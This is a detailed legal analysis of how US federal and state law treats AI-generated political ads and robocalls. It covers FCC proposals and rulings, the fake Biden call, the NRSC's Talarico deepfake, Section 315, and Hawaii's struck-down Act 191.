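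The National Association of Broadcasters and NCTA, the trade associations for the broadcast and cable industries the proposal would mainly have affected, also opposed it. Both disputed the FCC's authority and complained that using the same sentence for every use of AI would tell viewers little about whether an ad was deceptive. They also had a commercial reason to object, because a label that put off advertisers would have sent money to online services that didn't have to use one. FIRE objected on free speech grounds that the government would be making speakers attach its words to political speech, which would be a concern in any medium. Extending the rule to the internet would have answered Carr's complaint about inconsistent treatment of ads on different screens, but it would have strengthened FIRE's objection.

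Rosenworcel, the chair at the time, replied that AI had too much potential to manipulate voices and images in political ads for the agency to do nothing. In *Williams-Yulee v. Florida Bar* (2015), the Supreme Court held that a state need not address every aspect of a problem at once, even under strict scrutiny. Judges can be suspicious of rules that cover only part of a problem, but the FCC had an innocent explanation, because it had no power over the services it left out. That explanation answers a charge of favouritism better than it answers Carr's objection that a partial label might mislead people even if the agency's motives were good.

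The last comments were due on September 19, 2024, and the FCC did not adopt the rule before the election. Donald Trump made Carr the chair in January 2025, and the agency has not adopted the rule since.

### The fake Biden call and the ruling on AI voices

In January 2024, two days before New Hampshire's presidential primary, thousands of voters received a recorded call in an AI imitation of President Biden's voice. As Swenson (2026) recounts in *FCC considers allowing more political robocalls before midterms*, the voice suggested that they skip the primary and "save" their votes for the general election. Steve Kramer, a Democratic consultant who had been working for Biden's challenger Dean Phillips, was behind the call. Phillips's campaign denied knowing about it. Kramer also falsified the caller ID so that the call seemed to come from a former chair of the state's Democratic Party.

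The FCC ruled unanimously in February 2024 that the Telephone Consumer Protection Act of 1991 covered calls using AI-generated voices. The Act forbids calls to cellphones that use an "artificial or prerecorded voice" unless the recipient has agreed beforehand, with exceptions for emergencies and certain other calls. Congress did not define "artificial". The FCC reasoned that a cloned voice fits the word because no living person is speaking, and that Congress had wanted to protect people from such unwanted calls whatever the technology. The agency had asked for public comment on AI and robocalls in November 2023, and 26 state attorneys general had urged it to adopt this reading.

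The ruling depends on the kind of voice and the kind of telephone, regardless of whether the message is true. A campaign needs consent to call a cellphone with an accurate message in an AI version of its own candidate's voice. An impressionist who phones voters by hand and pretends to be the president does not break the ban on artificial voices. According to the FCC's *Political Campaign Robocalls and Robotexts Rules Consumer Guide*, campaigns may make prerecorded calls to landlines without prior consent, so the 1991 consent rule would not have stopped the fake Biden call from reaching them.

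Text messages are another gap, because a text has no voice. In a draft order of September 2026, the FCC applied the term "robocall" to any call with an artificial or prerecorded voice, but to a text message only if an automatic dialling system had sent it. An AI system can write a different false message for every voter, and the 1991 consent rule does not apply if the sender avoids such a dialling system. Which equipment counts is disputed. In May 2026, Joe Shields petitioned the FCC to treat as an autodialler any system in which a person merely clicks "send" to release thousands of texts an hour.

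In August 2024 the FCC proposed going further and requiring callers to disclose their use of AI. The proposal covered both texts and voice calls, from commercial and political callers alike. Bloomberg Law's *Political Consultants Fight FCC Move to Restrict AI Robocalls* reports that Consumer Reports and AARP, which represents older Americans, supported it, and that AARP thought disclosure would put people on their guard against fraud. Campaign consultants opposed it, and their trade association, AAPC (2024), called it overly broad and expensive to follow. The definition of an AI-generated call was wide enough to include any text produced with "predictive algorithms", a phrase that could arguably cover autocomplete. The FCC had not adopted this proposal either when Rosenworcel left office in January 2025.

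### What happened to the people who made the calls

Anyone who receives an illegal call under the 1991 Act can sue for $500, and a court can triple that sum if the caller broke the law knowingly. The FCC can also fine callers, and before AI voices were common it used this power against Jacob Wohl and Jack Burkman, whose recorded calls in 2020 falsely warned voters in majority-Black areas that voting by mail could lead to arrest and debt collection. The FCC fined them $4,500 for each of 1,141 calls made to cellphones without consent, a total of $5.1 million, and did not have to prove that anything in the recording was false.

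Kramer's main penalty came from a different part of telephone law. In September 2024 the FCC fined him $6 million for falsifying the caller ID, which is an offence only when done with intent to defraud or cause harm. Lingo Telecom, which had carried the calls, agreed to pay $1 million for failing to verify the caller ID information. New Hampshire also prosecuted Kramer for voter suppression and for impersonating a candidate, neither of which requires the use of a telephone. A jury acquitted him in June 2025. He said he had wanted to alert people to the dangers of AI.

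One verdict does not show that general election laws cannot deal with deepfakes. Kramer's lawyers had the unusual argument that the primary was not a real election, which they made to the jury because the national Democratic Party had refused to recognise it and Biden's name was not on the ballot. The FCC also had an easier case to prove, since a false caller ID number leaves a record, while the jury had to consider what Kramer was trying to do to voters.

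### The 2026 request to exempt political calls

On August 31, 2026, the Club for Growth, a conservative group that campaigns on economic policy, asked the FCC to let callers use prerecorded or AI voices for noncommercial political calls to cellphones without prior consent. The FCC's *Consumer and Governmental Affairs Bureau Seeks Comment on Petition for Expedited Waiver* (2026) invited comments four days later and set the deadline for replies at October 19, fifteen days before the midterm elections. Under the request, callers would have to let people opt out and could call each person at most three times within 30 days.

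The Club for Growth argued that automated calls would let campaigns reach more voters, in more languages, and would improve polling. It also argued that because campaigns can already play recordings to landlines without consent, allowing the same calls to cellphones would remove a distinction between two kinds of telephone. The group was objecting to regulation by medium, but its solution would give cellphone users less protection. Requiring consent for calls to landlines would remove the distinction just as completely.

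David McIntosh, the group's president, also argued in ABC News' *FCC considers allowing more political robocalls before midterms* (2026) that political speech should get the same treatment the FCC already gives to cellphone calls about package deliveries, bank accounts and doctor's appointments. The comparison has some force, because political speech ordinarily gets the strongest protection. But while the FCC can waive its own rules, it needs permission from Congress to suspend a statute, and Congress allowed it to exempt calls to cellphones only if they cost the recipient nothing. The agency used that power for the delivery and banking exemptions. The FCC's notice points to the same difficulty, noting that the request asks for a waiver but also seeks an exemption from the Act.

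In *Barr v. American Association of Political Consultants* (2020), the Supreme Court considered a similar complaint, that Congress let callers use robocalls to collect government debts but not for politics. The Court agreed that this favoured one subject over another, but it struck down the debt exception and left the ban in place for everyone. McIntosh can cite the case to argue that the government may not prefer some messages to others, but a court that agreed with him might respond by ending the exemption for delivery calls. Exempting political calls alone would create a new preference based on subject.

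Opponents worried mostly about how campaigns and impostors would use the permission. Anna Gomez, the only Democrat among the FCC's three commissioners, predicted "a tsunami of robocalls and misinformation". Tim Harper of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital rights group, told Swenson that an exemption just before an election would weaken a major deterrent. He and other critics acknowledged that other federal and state laws would still prohibit some deceptive messages. Those laws require proof about the content or purpose of a call, however, while the consent rule lets the FCC act without it. The exemption would also permit live conversations with an AI system. Mekela Panditharatne of the Brennan Center for Justice, a law and policy institute, warned that such a system could make false promises on a candidate's behalf.

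Stephen Rouzer of the National Consumer Law Center raised the risk of deepfakes that mimic recognisable voices in *Stop Efforts to Greenlight AI Robocalls Ahead of the Midterms* (2026). The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC) argued that unwanted calls to cellphones disturb people at least as much when they are political, and that the FCC had no workable definition of a political call. The lack of a definition is a serious problem for enforcement, because a fundraiser who pretends to represent a candidate would naturally describe the call as political, and the FCC would have to examine the message to decide whether the exemption covered it.

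The request was still pending on October 20, according to The Dispute Index's *Political AI robocalls without consent* (2026). EPIC was still publicly urging the FCC to reject it on October 30, four days before the election, and there is no sign that the agency granted it in time for the vote.

### Why the telephone ruling had firmer support

The FCC's two actions in 2024 differ mostly in how much Congress had already written into law. In 1991 Congress banned calls that use an artificial voice without consent and told the FCC to write the rules, so the agency only had to decide whether an AI-generated voice counted as artificial. No statute mentions AI in political ads or requires stations to report how an advertiser made its pictures, so the FCC had to argue that a general duty to serve the public interest includes labelling.

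That argument became harder to make in June 2024, a few weeks before the vote on the ads proposal. In *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo*, the Supreme Court held that judges must decide for themselves what an unclear statute means and no longer defer to an agency's reasonable reading. A year later, in *McLaughlin Chiropractic Associates v. McKesson*, the Court held that trial judges in private lawsuits need not follow the FCC's interpretation of the 1991 Act. The voice ruling is therefore open to challenge too, though it would probably survive because a computer-generated imitation of a voice is artificial in the everyday sense of the word.

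The telephone ruling is also easier to defend under the First Amendment because it applies to businesses and political campaigns alike and lets people consent to the calls, whereas the proposed label applied only to political ads. Yet the proposal failed on television, even though the FCC has more constitutional freedom to regulate television stations than to regulate almost any other speaker. Neither the First Amendment nor the boundary between channels fully explains this gap. Congress could have closed it for broadcasters by giving the FCC a clear instruction, though that instruction would still have had to survive a free speech challenge.

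### The executive order on a federal AI disclosure standard

On December 11, 2025, President Trump signed an executive order directing the FCC chair to open a proceeding on a possible national standard for reporting and disclosure about AI models, FedScoop reports. The standard would preempt, or override, any conflicting state laws. The chair must consult the White House's adviser on AI and cryptocurrency, then the investor David Sacks. Carr welcomed the order and told senators that the FCC would open the proceeding and was "open-minded on where that goes".

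Carr had already started to look for such a power. In September 2025 the FCC opened an inquiry into state and local barriers to building wired networks, and he said it would also ask whether state AI laws discouraged investment in them. The theory rests on the FCC's authority to override state laws that effectively prohibit telecommunications service. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Trump AI Plan Spurs FCC Review of State Regulations*, the FCC asked whether it should strike down such laws without waiting for a company to complain.

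The theory is weak for most AI laws. Duane Morris' *23 State Attorneys General Urge FCC to Stand Down* describes a filing in which 23 attorneys general listed state laws on subjects such as AI in rent-setting, consumer scams and the use of people's identities in endorsements, and argued that none was "remotely related" to limiting telecommunications networks. The FCC would have a stronger case against a state rule that blocked a fibre line to a data centre than against a rule about a fake endorsement. EPIC (2026), which filed with the advocacy group Free Press and the Surveillance Technology Oversight Project, went further, arguing that Congress had given the FCC no jurisdiction to preempt state AI regulation at all.

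The FCC repealed its own rules for internet providers after deciding that it lacked authority to impose them, then tried to stop states from writing replacements. In *Mozilla v. FCC* (2019), the federal appeals court in Washington rejected the blanket ban on state rules, reasoning that an agency with no power to regulate a subject generally has no power to preempt state law on it. No title of the Communications Act covers companies that make AI models, so the FCC would first have to find authority over those companies before it could preempt state laws that regulate them. In 2024, Brendan Carr, then an FCC commissioner, denied that the agency had the authority to make even television stations, which it licenses, label AI content in political ads.

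It is unclear whether the FCC has opened the proceeding. The order tied the timing to a list of burdensome state laws that the Commerce Department was to prepare. An executive order also cannot give an agency powers that Congress has withheld. In late November, Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) reported that EPIC had contested every federal move towards preemption since the order. A Utah lawmaker, an industry representative and a privacy advocate still disagreed about preemption at a debate a few days later, which Keith covered in *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (2026).

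A standard for AI models would be function-based, since it would apply to developers wherever their output appeared, but it might not help someone watching a fake video of a senator on television. The order mentions reporting and disclosure for models, which could mean documents about how a company trains and tests a system, without labels on its output. Radio Ink's *FCC Chair Praises Trump Order On National AI Standards* nevertheless suggested that the order could reshape how broadcasters disclose AI-generated political ads and synthetic voices. If the FCC adopted a standard that required only developer documents, and courts let it override state labelling laws, television viewers would have less information about AI in political ads than they have now.

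## One AI attack ad on broadcast, cable, streaming and YouTube

The FCC never adopted its labelling proposal, so campaigns entered the 2026 midterms with no federal rule on how to present AI-generated video. On March 11, 2026, the National Republican Senatorial Committee (NRSC), the campaign arm of Senate Republicans, released an ad in which an AI version of Texas state representative James Talarico reads his old social media posts. Talarico had won the Democratic nomination for the U.S. Senate the week before. *Texas has its own Zohran Mamdani* (Cooper, 2026) attributes that victory to his fame from viral videos.

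### The video and its label

The ad lasts 85 seconds. According to the NRSC's transcript, a narrator introduces "a dramatic reading of James Talarico's most memorable tweets", and a lifelike Talarico then faces the camera and reads posts about race, religion and transgender issues. Between posts, the figure adds remarks such as "So true, so true" and "Oh I love this one too!"

Talarico wrote the posts, mostly in 2021, but Dale's *Republicans release AI deepfake of James Talarico* found no evidence that he made the remarks between them. A source familiar with the committee's thinking told Dale that the ad only visualised "Talarico's real words", and had no comment on the additions. The additions change the meaning by showing Talarico endorsing in 2026 what he wrote five years earlier. The committee had used the same technique on Senator Chuck Schumer during the 2025 government shutdown, according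 to the Washington Examiner's *Senate GOP uses James Talarico's words against him with deepfake attack ad* (2026).

The NRSC voluntarily added the words "AI GENERATED" in the bottom right corner, where they appear for about three seconds near the start. They then shrink and fade for more than a minute while the fake Talarico speaks, and return slightly larger for the last five seconds. Hany Farid, a digital forensics specialist at the University of California, Berkeley, told Dale that he missed the label the first time he watched the ad and that someone scrolling through X or YouTube would miss it too.

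The NRSC called the video a "digital ad". It posted the video on X, according to Common Dreams' *'This Should Be Illegal'* (2026), and Broadcast Law Blog's *AI in Political Attack Ads* describes a copy on YouTube. A standard television spot lasts thirty seconds, so a station would probably have needed a shorter version. The FEC's rules did not require the NRSC to identify itself in a video it posted without paying for placement. The NRSC included its logo anyway, which makes it hard to argue that it was posing as Talarico's own campaign.

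### What Texas law covered

Since 2019, the Texas Election Code's *Regulating Political Advertising and Campaign Communications* has made it a crime to make a deepfake video and have it "published or distributed" during the last 30 days before an election, if the aim is to harm a candidate or sway the result. The video must appear to show a real person doing something that never happened, and its maker must have intended to deceive. The maximum penalty is a year in jail.

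The NRSC released its ad 76 days before the Republican runoff and almost eight months before the general election, well outside the 30-day period. This kind of deadline suits television better than the internet, because a station airs an ad at a recorded time, while a video posted in March may still attract viewers in October. The statute is unclear on whether leaving the video online counts as distributing it again.

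The Texas deepfake law may also not apply because Talarico was seeking a federal office. Under the Texas Election Code's *Federal Office Excluded*, the part of the code that contains the deepfake offence "does not apply to a candidate for an office of the federal government". Common Dreams, writing about a later AI ad against Talarico, took this to mean that the deepfake law covers only state races. A narrower reading would exempt federal candidates but not the groups that attack them. A Senate candidate could then publish a fake of an opponent the day before the vote, while a party committee that did the same would risk prosecution.

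Even in a state race during the final month, prosecutors would have had to prove that the group intended to deceive, even though it had labelled its video and called it a dramatic reading. None of these obstacles depends on the channel, because the words "published or distributed" cover a television broadcast as well as a post on X.

Talarico had tried to tighten the law himself in 2025 with *H.B. No. 2795*, which would have removed the 30-day limit and created a lesser offence for altered still images, with a clear label as a defence. The bill did not pass. It also kept the exclusion of federal candidates, so it might not have helped him in a Senate race.

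### Equal time and the no-censorship rule

Under Section 315 of the Communications Act (*47 USC 315*), a television station could have turned down the video if the NRSC had offered it, but could not have rejected it because of its content if a candidate had.

Under Section 315's equal-time rule, a station that lets one legally qualified candidate use its airtime must give "equal opportunities" to every other candidate for the same office. If the first candidate paid, rivals have a right to buy comparable time but not to get it free. Appearances on genuine newscasts, news interviews and certain other news programmes do not trigger the rule. The NRSC's ad would not have entitled Talarico's opponents to equal time because he "appeared" in it, since the FCC counts only positive appearances as a candidate's use of a station.

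The no-censorship rule, in the same sentence, denies the station any "power of censorship" over what candidates broadcast under the section. Section 315 does not itself require a station to give candidates airtime, but Section 312 lets the FCC revoke the licence of a commercial station that wilfully or repeatedly denies federal candidates reasonable access. A Texas station therefore cannot avoid a Senate candidate's deepfake by refusing to sell time to Senate candidates.

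Local cable systems have most of these duties. Section 315 of the U.S. Code provision defines "broadcasting station" to include a cable system, but only "for purposes of this section", so the access duty in Section 312 does not apply to them. A cable operator may refuse to sell time to all Senate candidates, but once it sells to one, it must treat the others equally and may not censor their ads.

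The rule left open what would happen if a candidate used the time to defame someone. In 1956 A. C. Townley, a minor candidate for the U.S. Senate in North Dakota, got equal time on the station WDAY. He accused his opponents of conspiring with the state's Farmers Union to set up a "Communist Farmers Union Soviet". The station had warned him that the speech might be libellous but aired it uncut because it believed Section 315 required this. The Farmers Union sued for libel.

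In *Farmers Union v. WDAY* (1959), the U.S. Supreme Court held 5–4 that a station may not cut a candidate's remarks for being potentially defamatory and is not liable for them under state law. Justice Hugo Black, writing for the majority, reasoned that whether a statement is defamatory "is rarely clear" and that a station forced to decide quickly would tend to cut anything doubtful. He concluded that Congress, having forbidden stations to censor candidates, could not have meant to make them liable for remarks they could not remove. The four dissenters agreed that the station had to air the speech but thought that state libel law should still apply.

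The immunity covers the station but not the candidate, so the Farmers Union could still have sued Townley. According to Broadcast Law Blog, the no-censorship rule has exceptions only in extreme circumstances, such as an ad that would violate federal criminal law.

Petro and Bartlett, in *AI in Political Advertising*, explain that the rule protects ads bought by a candidate or the candidate's authorised committee. Ads from outside groups have no protection from censorship, and stations have no immunity for airing them. Party committees are harder to classify when they coordinate their spending with a candidate. In March 2026 the FCC's Media Bureau issued guidance that would have let certain coordinated party ads qualify for the discounted rates that stations must offer candidates. Winslow (2026), in *Federal Appeals Court Blocks FCC's Political Ad Rules*, reported that a federal appeals court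 sided with four Democratic candidates who challenged the guidance. That dispute was about rates, but the same uncertainty could arise when a station wants to reject a coordinated ad.

### The same video on five channels

Later in the Texas campaign, both a candidate and an outside group ran AI attack ads. Ken Paxton, the state attorney general and Talarico's Republican opponent, ran one in which a fake Talarico writes in a Bible with a crayon and delivers an invented monologue on God and gender. Axios' *An explosion of AI deepfakes is redefining American elections* (2026) describes another, from the pro-Trump group Citizens for Sanity, in which Talarico wears a dress and sings about transgender children.

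The tables below cover a hypothetical case in which the sponsor of the NRSC's video wants to run it in the last weeks before the November election. In the first table, Paxton's campaign buys the ad and adds his spoken approval.

| Channel | May it refuse the ad because of its content? | Must it carry the ad? | Who can be sued? | Federal disclosures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Local TV station | No, except in extreme cases | Yes, within reasonable limits on time | Paxton's campaign | Payer, Paxton's spoken approval, entry in the station's public political file |
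| Local cable system | No, except in extreme cases | Only if it sells time to another Senate candidate | Paxton's campaign | Same as for a local station |
| National cable network | Yes | No | The campaign and the network | Payer and Paxton's spoken approval |
| Streaming service | Yes | No | The campaign and possibly the service | Written notice of the payer, probably |
| YouTube | Yes | No | The campaign; Section 230 generally protects YouTube | Written notice of the payer if the placement is paid |

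In the second table, the NRSC or another outside group buys the same ad without coordinating with Paxton.

| Channel | May it refuse the ad because of its content? | Must it carry the ad? | Who can be sued? | Federal disclosures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Local TV station | Yes | No | The group and the station | Payer, spoken statement of responsibility, entry in the public political file |
| Local cable system | Yes | No | The group and the cable operator | Same as for a local station |
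| National cable network | Yes | No | The group and the network | Payer and spoken statement of responsibility |
| Streaming service | Yes | No | The group and possibly the service | Written notice of the payer, probably |
| YouTube | Yes | No | The group; Section 230 generally protects YouTube | Written notice of the payer if the placement is paid |

No federal rule requires an AI label in any of these ten cases. The streaming rows are marked "probably" because it is unclear whether the FEC's definition of a public communication covers streaming services. An outside group that is not a registered political committee may also have to report the ad as an electioneering communication if it runs on the first three channels, but not if it runs on a streaming service or YouTube.

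A cable operator usually sells a few minutes of advertising each hour on national channels such as CNN, and the network sells the rest. CNN could reject Paxton's ad for a national slot, but viewers in Dallas could still see it a few minutes later in the same programme, because their cable company sells the local slots and could not refuse him one.

Liability is least settled for streaming services. Broadcast Law Blog warns that they may be liable even for candidates' ads, because the no-censorship rule, and therefore the WDAY immunity, does not apply to them. Section 230 might protect a service that only inserts someone else's finished ad, but not one that helped edit it.

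### What Talarico could do about it

Suppose Talarico's lawyers wrote to everyone carrying the ad and demanded that they stop. If the NRSC had bought the airtime, the letter would worry a local station, because a station can be liable for an outside group's ad and the risk grows once someone has warned it that the ad is false. Broadcast Law Blog mentions two recent lawsuits against broadcasters over ads that used conventional editing to change what a candidate seemed to say. Many stations would ask the NRSC for evidence, and some would pull the ad to be safe.

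If Paxton's campaign had bought the time, the station would have to reply that it could do nothing. YouTube could remove the video in either case, and Section 230 would usually protect it whether or not it did, so the letter would rely more on YouTube's policies than on the threat of damages.

The threat of a lawsuit over this video may be weak on any channel. Talarico is a public figure, so to win a defamation case he would have to show that the sponsor made a false and damaging statement of fact, knowing it was false or seriously doubting its truth. The NRSC could reply that the posts were real and that "So true" is too vague to be a statement of fact. Talarico could answer that the ad falsely shows him repeating and approving the posts today, but the label and the narrator's introduction would give the NRSC a further defence. These arguments would be much the same on television and on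 YouTube. Talarico could sue much more easily over an ad that showed him making an invented confession to taking a bribe.

Section 315's no-censorship rule creates the only gap that clearly comes from the channel. Under this rule, a local broadcast station has less freedom than Netflix or YouTube to reject a candidate's deepfake ad, even though broadcast television is the most heavily regulated of the five channels. Extending Section 315 to streaming would treat the channels alike by forcing more companies to carry such ads.

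Repealing the rule would also remove the difference, but a station owner could then sell time to one candidate and reject the opponent's ads as misleading. This danger grows as ownership becomes concentrated. The FCC has approved the transfer of TEGNA's stations to Nexstar, already a large owner, so one company's refusal of an ad could affect many cities at once. Candidates short of money would suffer most, because they depend on a few local stations and cannot easily afford to advertise elsewhere.

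Congress could instead allow stations to reject only AI impersonations. In some ways, impersonation would be easier to judge than libel, the issue in WDAY. A station could ask the campaign to certify whether Talarico ever spoke the words on camera, whereas deciding whether a speech is libellous takes a lawyer. The NRSC's ad would still be difficult, because a station would have to decide whether a fake voice reading real posts was an impersonation, and whether the invented remarks between the posts made a difference. It would often have to decide within a day, while one campaign's lawyers demanded that the ad run and the other's demanded that it stop.

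The rule also worked differently when candidates spoke for themselves. Voters in North Dakota heard Townley make his accusation and could consider its source. A viewer who half watches a Paxton ad hears the accusation in what sounds like Talarico's own voice, and learns only from the approval message that Paxton paid for it. The label the FCC proposed in 2024 would leave the candidate's message intact.

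### AI ads in the 2026 midterms

The Wesleyan Media Project, a university research group that tracks political advertising, found less than $50,000 of spending on AI-generated ads in the 2024 campaigns. Its first count for 2026, published in May, found 33 ads and about $20 million in spending. By early September the total was 164 ads and almost $80 million, according to the project's *At Least $80 Million Spent on AI Ads This Cycle* (2026). By October 11 it was 220 ads and more than $137 million, according to Rogelberg's *Political campaigns have poured $137 million on AI-made ads* (2026). After the election, Deck's *Political campaigns spent $187 million promoting AI-generated ads in the 2026 midterms* (2026) put spending at $187 million, more than 3,000 times the 2024 amount.

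More than 70% of the ads in the October sample did not disclose their use of AI. Some of those omissions are harmless, as when AI replaced stock footage of a handshake, but the percentage does not separate these ads from ones that fabricate a candidate's words. The true undisclosed share is probably higher, because the project finds AI ads partly by searching for AI disclaimers and so is more likely to find labelled ads. In September, undisclosed ads made up 69% of the sample but 78% of the spending, so their sponsors spent more per ad on average than sponsors of labelled ads.

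Republican campaigns and groups ran 81% of the ads in October and spent 88% of the money. Travis Ridout, one of the project's directors, told Rogelberg that Republican voters were more likely to accept AI ads because their party's leaders had backed the technology. Democrats used AI too. Sarah Kreps, who directs Cornell University's Tech Policy Institute, told Dale that its use would probably become routine in both parties because neither would want to give the other an advantage.

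The totals combine television, streaming and other online advertising, so they can't be used to compare how often ads on each channel were labeled. Much of the campaign's spending had already moved away from traditional television. Wesleyan Media Project's *Nearly 30 percent of ad spending to-date is via streaming* put all political ad spending at about $1.7 billion by May 2026. The nearly 30 percent spent on streaming went to companies that are allowed to refuse any ad.

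Candidates' own ads varied just as much. In the Texas Republican primary, Paxton's campaign showed a fake version of Senator John Cornyn dancing with a Democratic congresswoman, and disclosed in small text at the end that some of the video was AI satire. Cornyn's campaign showed another rival, Wesley Hunt, holding a Pomeranian in scenes that never happened, and disclosed nothing. A local station that sold time for either ad would have had to air it unchanged.

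More than 30 states had passed some kind of law on AI in campaign ads by June 2026, according to *AI Restrictions in Political Ads* (2026). Most of these laws require a label. A station cannot easily comply if a candidate supplies an unlabelled ad that federal law forbids the station to edit. Petro and Bartlett expect that federal law, Section 315, to weaken state rules for this reason. Some state laws include exemptions for broadcasters.

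## State election laws that exempt broadcasters: Hawaii and California

More than 30 states have passed laws on AI in political ads, and the law firm Wiley's *AI Restrictions in Political Ads* sorts them into three types. Most require a label, as in New Mexico and Mississippi. Colorado and Washington also require a tag in the file's metadata, which viewers do not normally see. Maryland and Texas ban realistic AI imitations made to deceive voters. Montana and Virginia give people a right in their own face and voice, so a candidate could sue over an AI imitation much as a company sues over a copied trademark. Some states that recognise such a right exempt political campaigns, so a candidate there could not use it against an opponent's ad.

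### How the laws treat stations and websites

States also had to decide whether a station or website that carries an ad shares liability with whoever made or paid for it. *11 States Now Have Laws Limiting Artificial Intelligence, Deep Fakes* (Oxenford, 2024) compares the laws that existed that April. Texas and Wisconsin regulated only the people who create an ad, so stations there needed no exemption. Other laws also covered distributors, but most states exempted media companies that simply run ads for payment. New Mexico exempted a company only if it adopted a policy against unlabelled AI ads and gave it to advertisers, and Michigan set the same condition for online publishers. Minnesota had no exemption. Lawmakers elsewhere proposed to exempt a company only if it made "reasonable" or "good faith" efforts to catch unlawful ads, or only if it had no reason to know that an ad contained a deepfake.

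Oxenford, a lawyer who advises broadcasters, objects to such conditions because a state that fined a station for a missing label on a candidate's ad would be punishing it for obeying the federal no-censorship rule. An unlabelled deepfake would not normally fall under the exceptions to that rule that the FCC has informally suggested, which cover only legally obscene ads and possibly ads that endanger public safety, for example by playing the emergency alert tone.

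But the no-censorship rule justifies an exemption only for candidates' own ads. For outside groups' ads, which stations may refuse, Oxenford argues that detection tools often flag ads that contain no AI and that small stations cannot afford good ones. If stations were liable, he expects that candidates would answer every attack ad by claiming it was AI-generated, and that many stations would give up political advertising wherever federal law let them. This is an industry lawyer's forecast, but the detection problem is real. New Mexico's condition avoids much of it because stations have to tell advertisers the rule but don't have to detect AI.

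### Hawaii's Act 191

Governor Josh Green signed Hawaii's law, Act 191, in July 2024. The Motion Picture Association, which represents the big film studios, had asked for an exemption for parody and satire. Alliance Defending Freedom's *The Babylon Bee v. Lopez* reports that the legislature passed the bill without one, unanimously in the House and with one senator opposed. The legal group, which campaigns on religious freedom and free speech, later represented the law's challengers.

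The U.S. District Court for the District of Hawaii's *Order (1) Granting Plaintiffs' Motion for Summary Judgment* (2026) sets out the Act's main provisions. Information counted as "materially deceptive media" if it met four conditions:

- it was an "advertisement";
- it showed a person saying or doing something that the person did not say or do;
- it would make a reasonable viewer or listener believe that the person had said or done it;
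- its maker used AI or other "digital technology".

"Advertisement" had an unusually wide meaning, covering any communication, paid or unpaid, that identified a candidate or ballot question, even by implication, and took a side. It excluded small items such as bumper stickers. From the first working day of February in each even-numbered year until the general election, the Act forbade anyone to distribute such media in reckless disregard of the risk that it would harm a candidate's reputation or chances, or change how people voted, whether or not the distributor intended to deceive anyone.

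Hawaii's law defined "distribute" as conveying information "by any means", so its ban applied to every medium, but its exemptions differed by medium. Broadcasters, cable operators and satellite television providers were exempt unless they had helped to create the media. Streaming services, cloud services and other online services were exempt for content that someone else supplied, but not if they knew the content was deceptive and intended to deceive a Hawaii resident.

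Suppose a group had made an unlabelled fake ad in which Governor Green promised to close a rural hospital. A Honolulu television station could have aired it without liability under the Act, even if its managers knew it was fake, as long as they had no part in making it. A streaming service that knew the ad was fake would also have avoided liability unless it meant to deceive people. A resident who recklessly reposted the video on Facebook would have had no exemption, even though she had not made it either. A newspaper that printed a still from it on paper would also have had no exemption, because the Act's list of exemptions left out print.

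This exemption went further than federal law required. The no-censorship rule would have required the station to air the video if one of Green's rivals had bought the time, but the Act also protected a station that chose to air an outside group's ad. It exempted the medium over which the Supreme Court has allowed the most government control, while people who post online remained subject to the law. The Court's broadcasting decisions concerned a federal regulator, though, and a state might not have the same latitude.

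Anyone could avoid liability by adding a disclaimer that the media had been altered and showed something that did not happen. In a video, the disclaimer had to stay on screen throughout, in letters at least as large as any other text. In an audio recording, it had to be spoken at the beginning and the end. Anyone who had edited existing footage also had to direct viewers to the original. The NRSC's label on its Talarico video, which shrank and faded while the fake Talarico spoke, would not have met these requirements.

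Because the Act allowed deceptive media that carried a disclaimer, The Volokh Conspiracy's *Hawaii Deceptive Election-Related Deepfake Disclaimer Requirement Struck Down*, a law blog post, treats it as a labelling rule. A first offence was a petty misdemeanour, a second within five years was a misdemeanour, and one intended to cause violence was a felony. Alliance Defending Freedom's *The Babylon Bee v. Lopez Case* (2025) adds that offenders risked jail and a ten-year ban from public office. The person depicted could sue for damages, as could any organisation representing voters whom the media was likely to deceive.

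### Babylon Bee v. Lopez

The Babylon Bee, a satirical news site with more than twenty million monthly viewers, sued in June 2025 together with Dawn O'Brien, a Hawaii resident with about 7,500 Facebook followers. O'Brien wanted to post AI-generated images of President Trump endorsing Green, a Democrat, and of Green holding signs with messages such as "Free speech is cancelled", but she was unwilling to add a disclaimer. Judge Shanlyn Park ruled for both plaintiffs on January 30, 2026, three days before the Act's restrictions were due to resume.

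Hawaii first argued that the plaintiffs had nothing to fear because the Act covered only clear appeals to vote for or against someone, and no reasonable viewer would believe satire. Park disagreed because the Act had no exception for satire, readers had mistaken the Bee's headlines for real news, and the state had never promised not to prosecute. Even if it had made that promise, private organisations could sue over a likely deception without showing that anyone had been deceived.

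Park then found that the Act was content-based because it applied only to speech about candidates and ballot questions. Hawaii had conceded that the Act regulated speech by subject. Park treated the disclaimer as content-based too, since it changed what a satirist was saying. She also held that the Act did not fit the exceptions for defamation and fraud, which usually require actual harm, because it punished people for creating a risk of harm.

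In one short paragraph on the exemptions, Park held that the Act placed "different obligations on different speakers depending on who they are", as well as on how much they knew about the media and how far removed they were from it. Hawaii had admitted that the Act distinguished between speakers. Park therefore described the Act as discriminating by both content and speaker, and applied strict scrutiny.

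The result depended little on that paragraph. The finding on content triggered strict scrutiny by itself, and Park did not mention the exemptions when she explained why the Act failed the test. The plaintiffs had argued that such a selective law could not serve a compelling interest, but she held that protecting elections from deepfakes was compelling. She also did not discuss the no-censorship rule, which gave Hawaii a reason to treat stations differently for some ads. Under *Turner*, a distinction between media does not automatically trigger strict scrutiny, so a court considering the exemptions alone might have upheld them. If Hawaii had deleted them, the Act would still have failed, and it would also have conflicted with federal law whenever a candidate bought television time for an unlabelled deepfake.

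The Act failed because Hawaii had not shown that it needed to restrict speech. Park named three alternatives:

- **Answering false speech.** The state could publish corrections or keep a database of deceptive media. The experts disagreed about whether this works, but she found it "viable".
- **Educating voters.** Hawaii's own expert agreed that people with better media skills are more likely to spot political deepfakes, and mainly objected that teaching them would cost more than a ban.
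- **Enforcing existing law.** Hawaii already punishes knowingly false statements about when, where and how to vote, and it conceded that much of what the Act covered was also defamation.

Park also ruled that the Act covered too much lawful speech. "Digital technology" could include the smallest edit to a photograph, and the state's lawyer conceded that the Act applied to a direct message seen by one person. Park found the Act too vague as well, because speakers and prosecutors had to guess how likely a post was to change somebody's vote.

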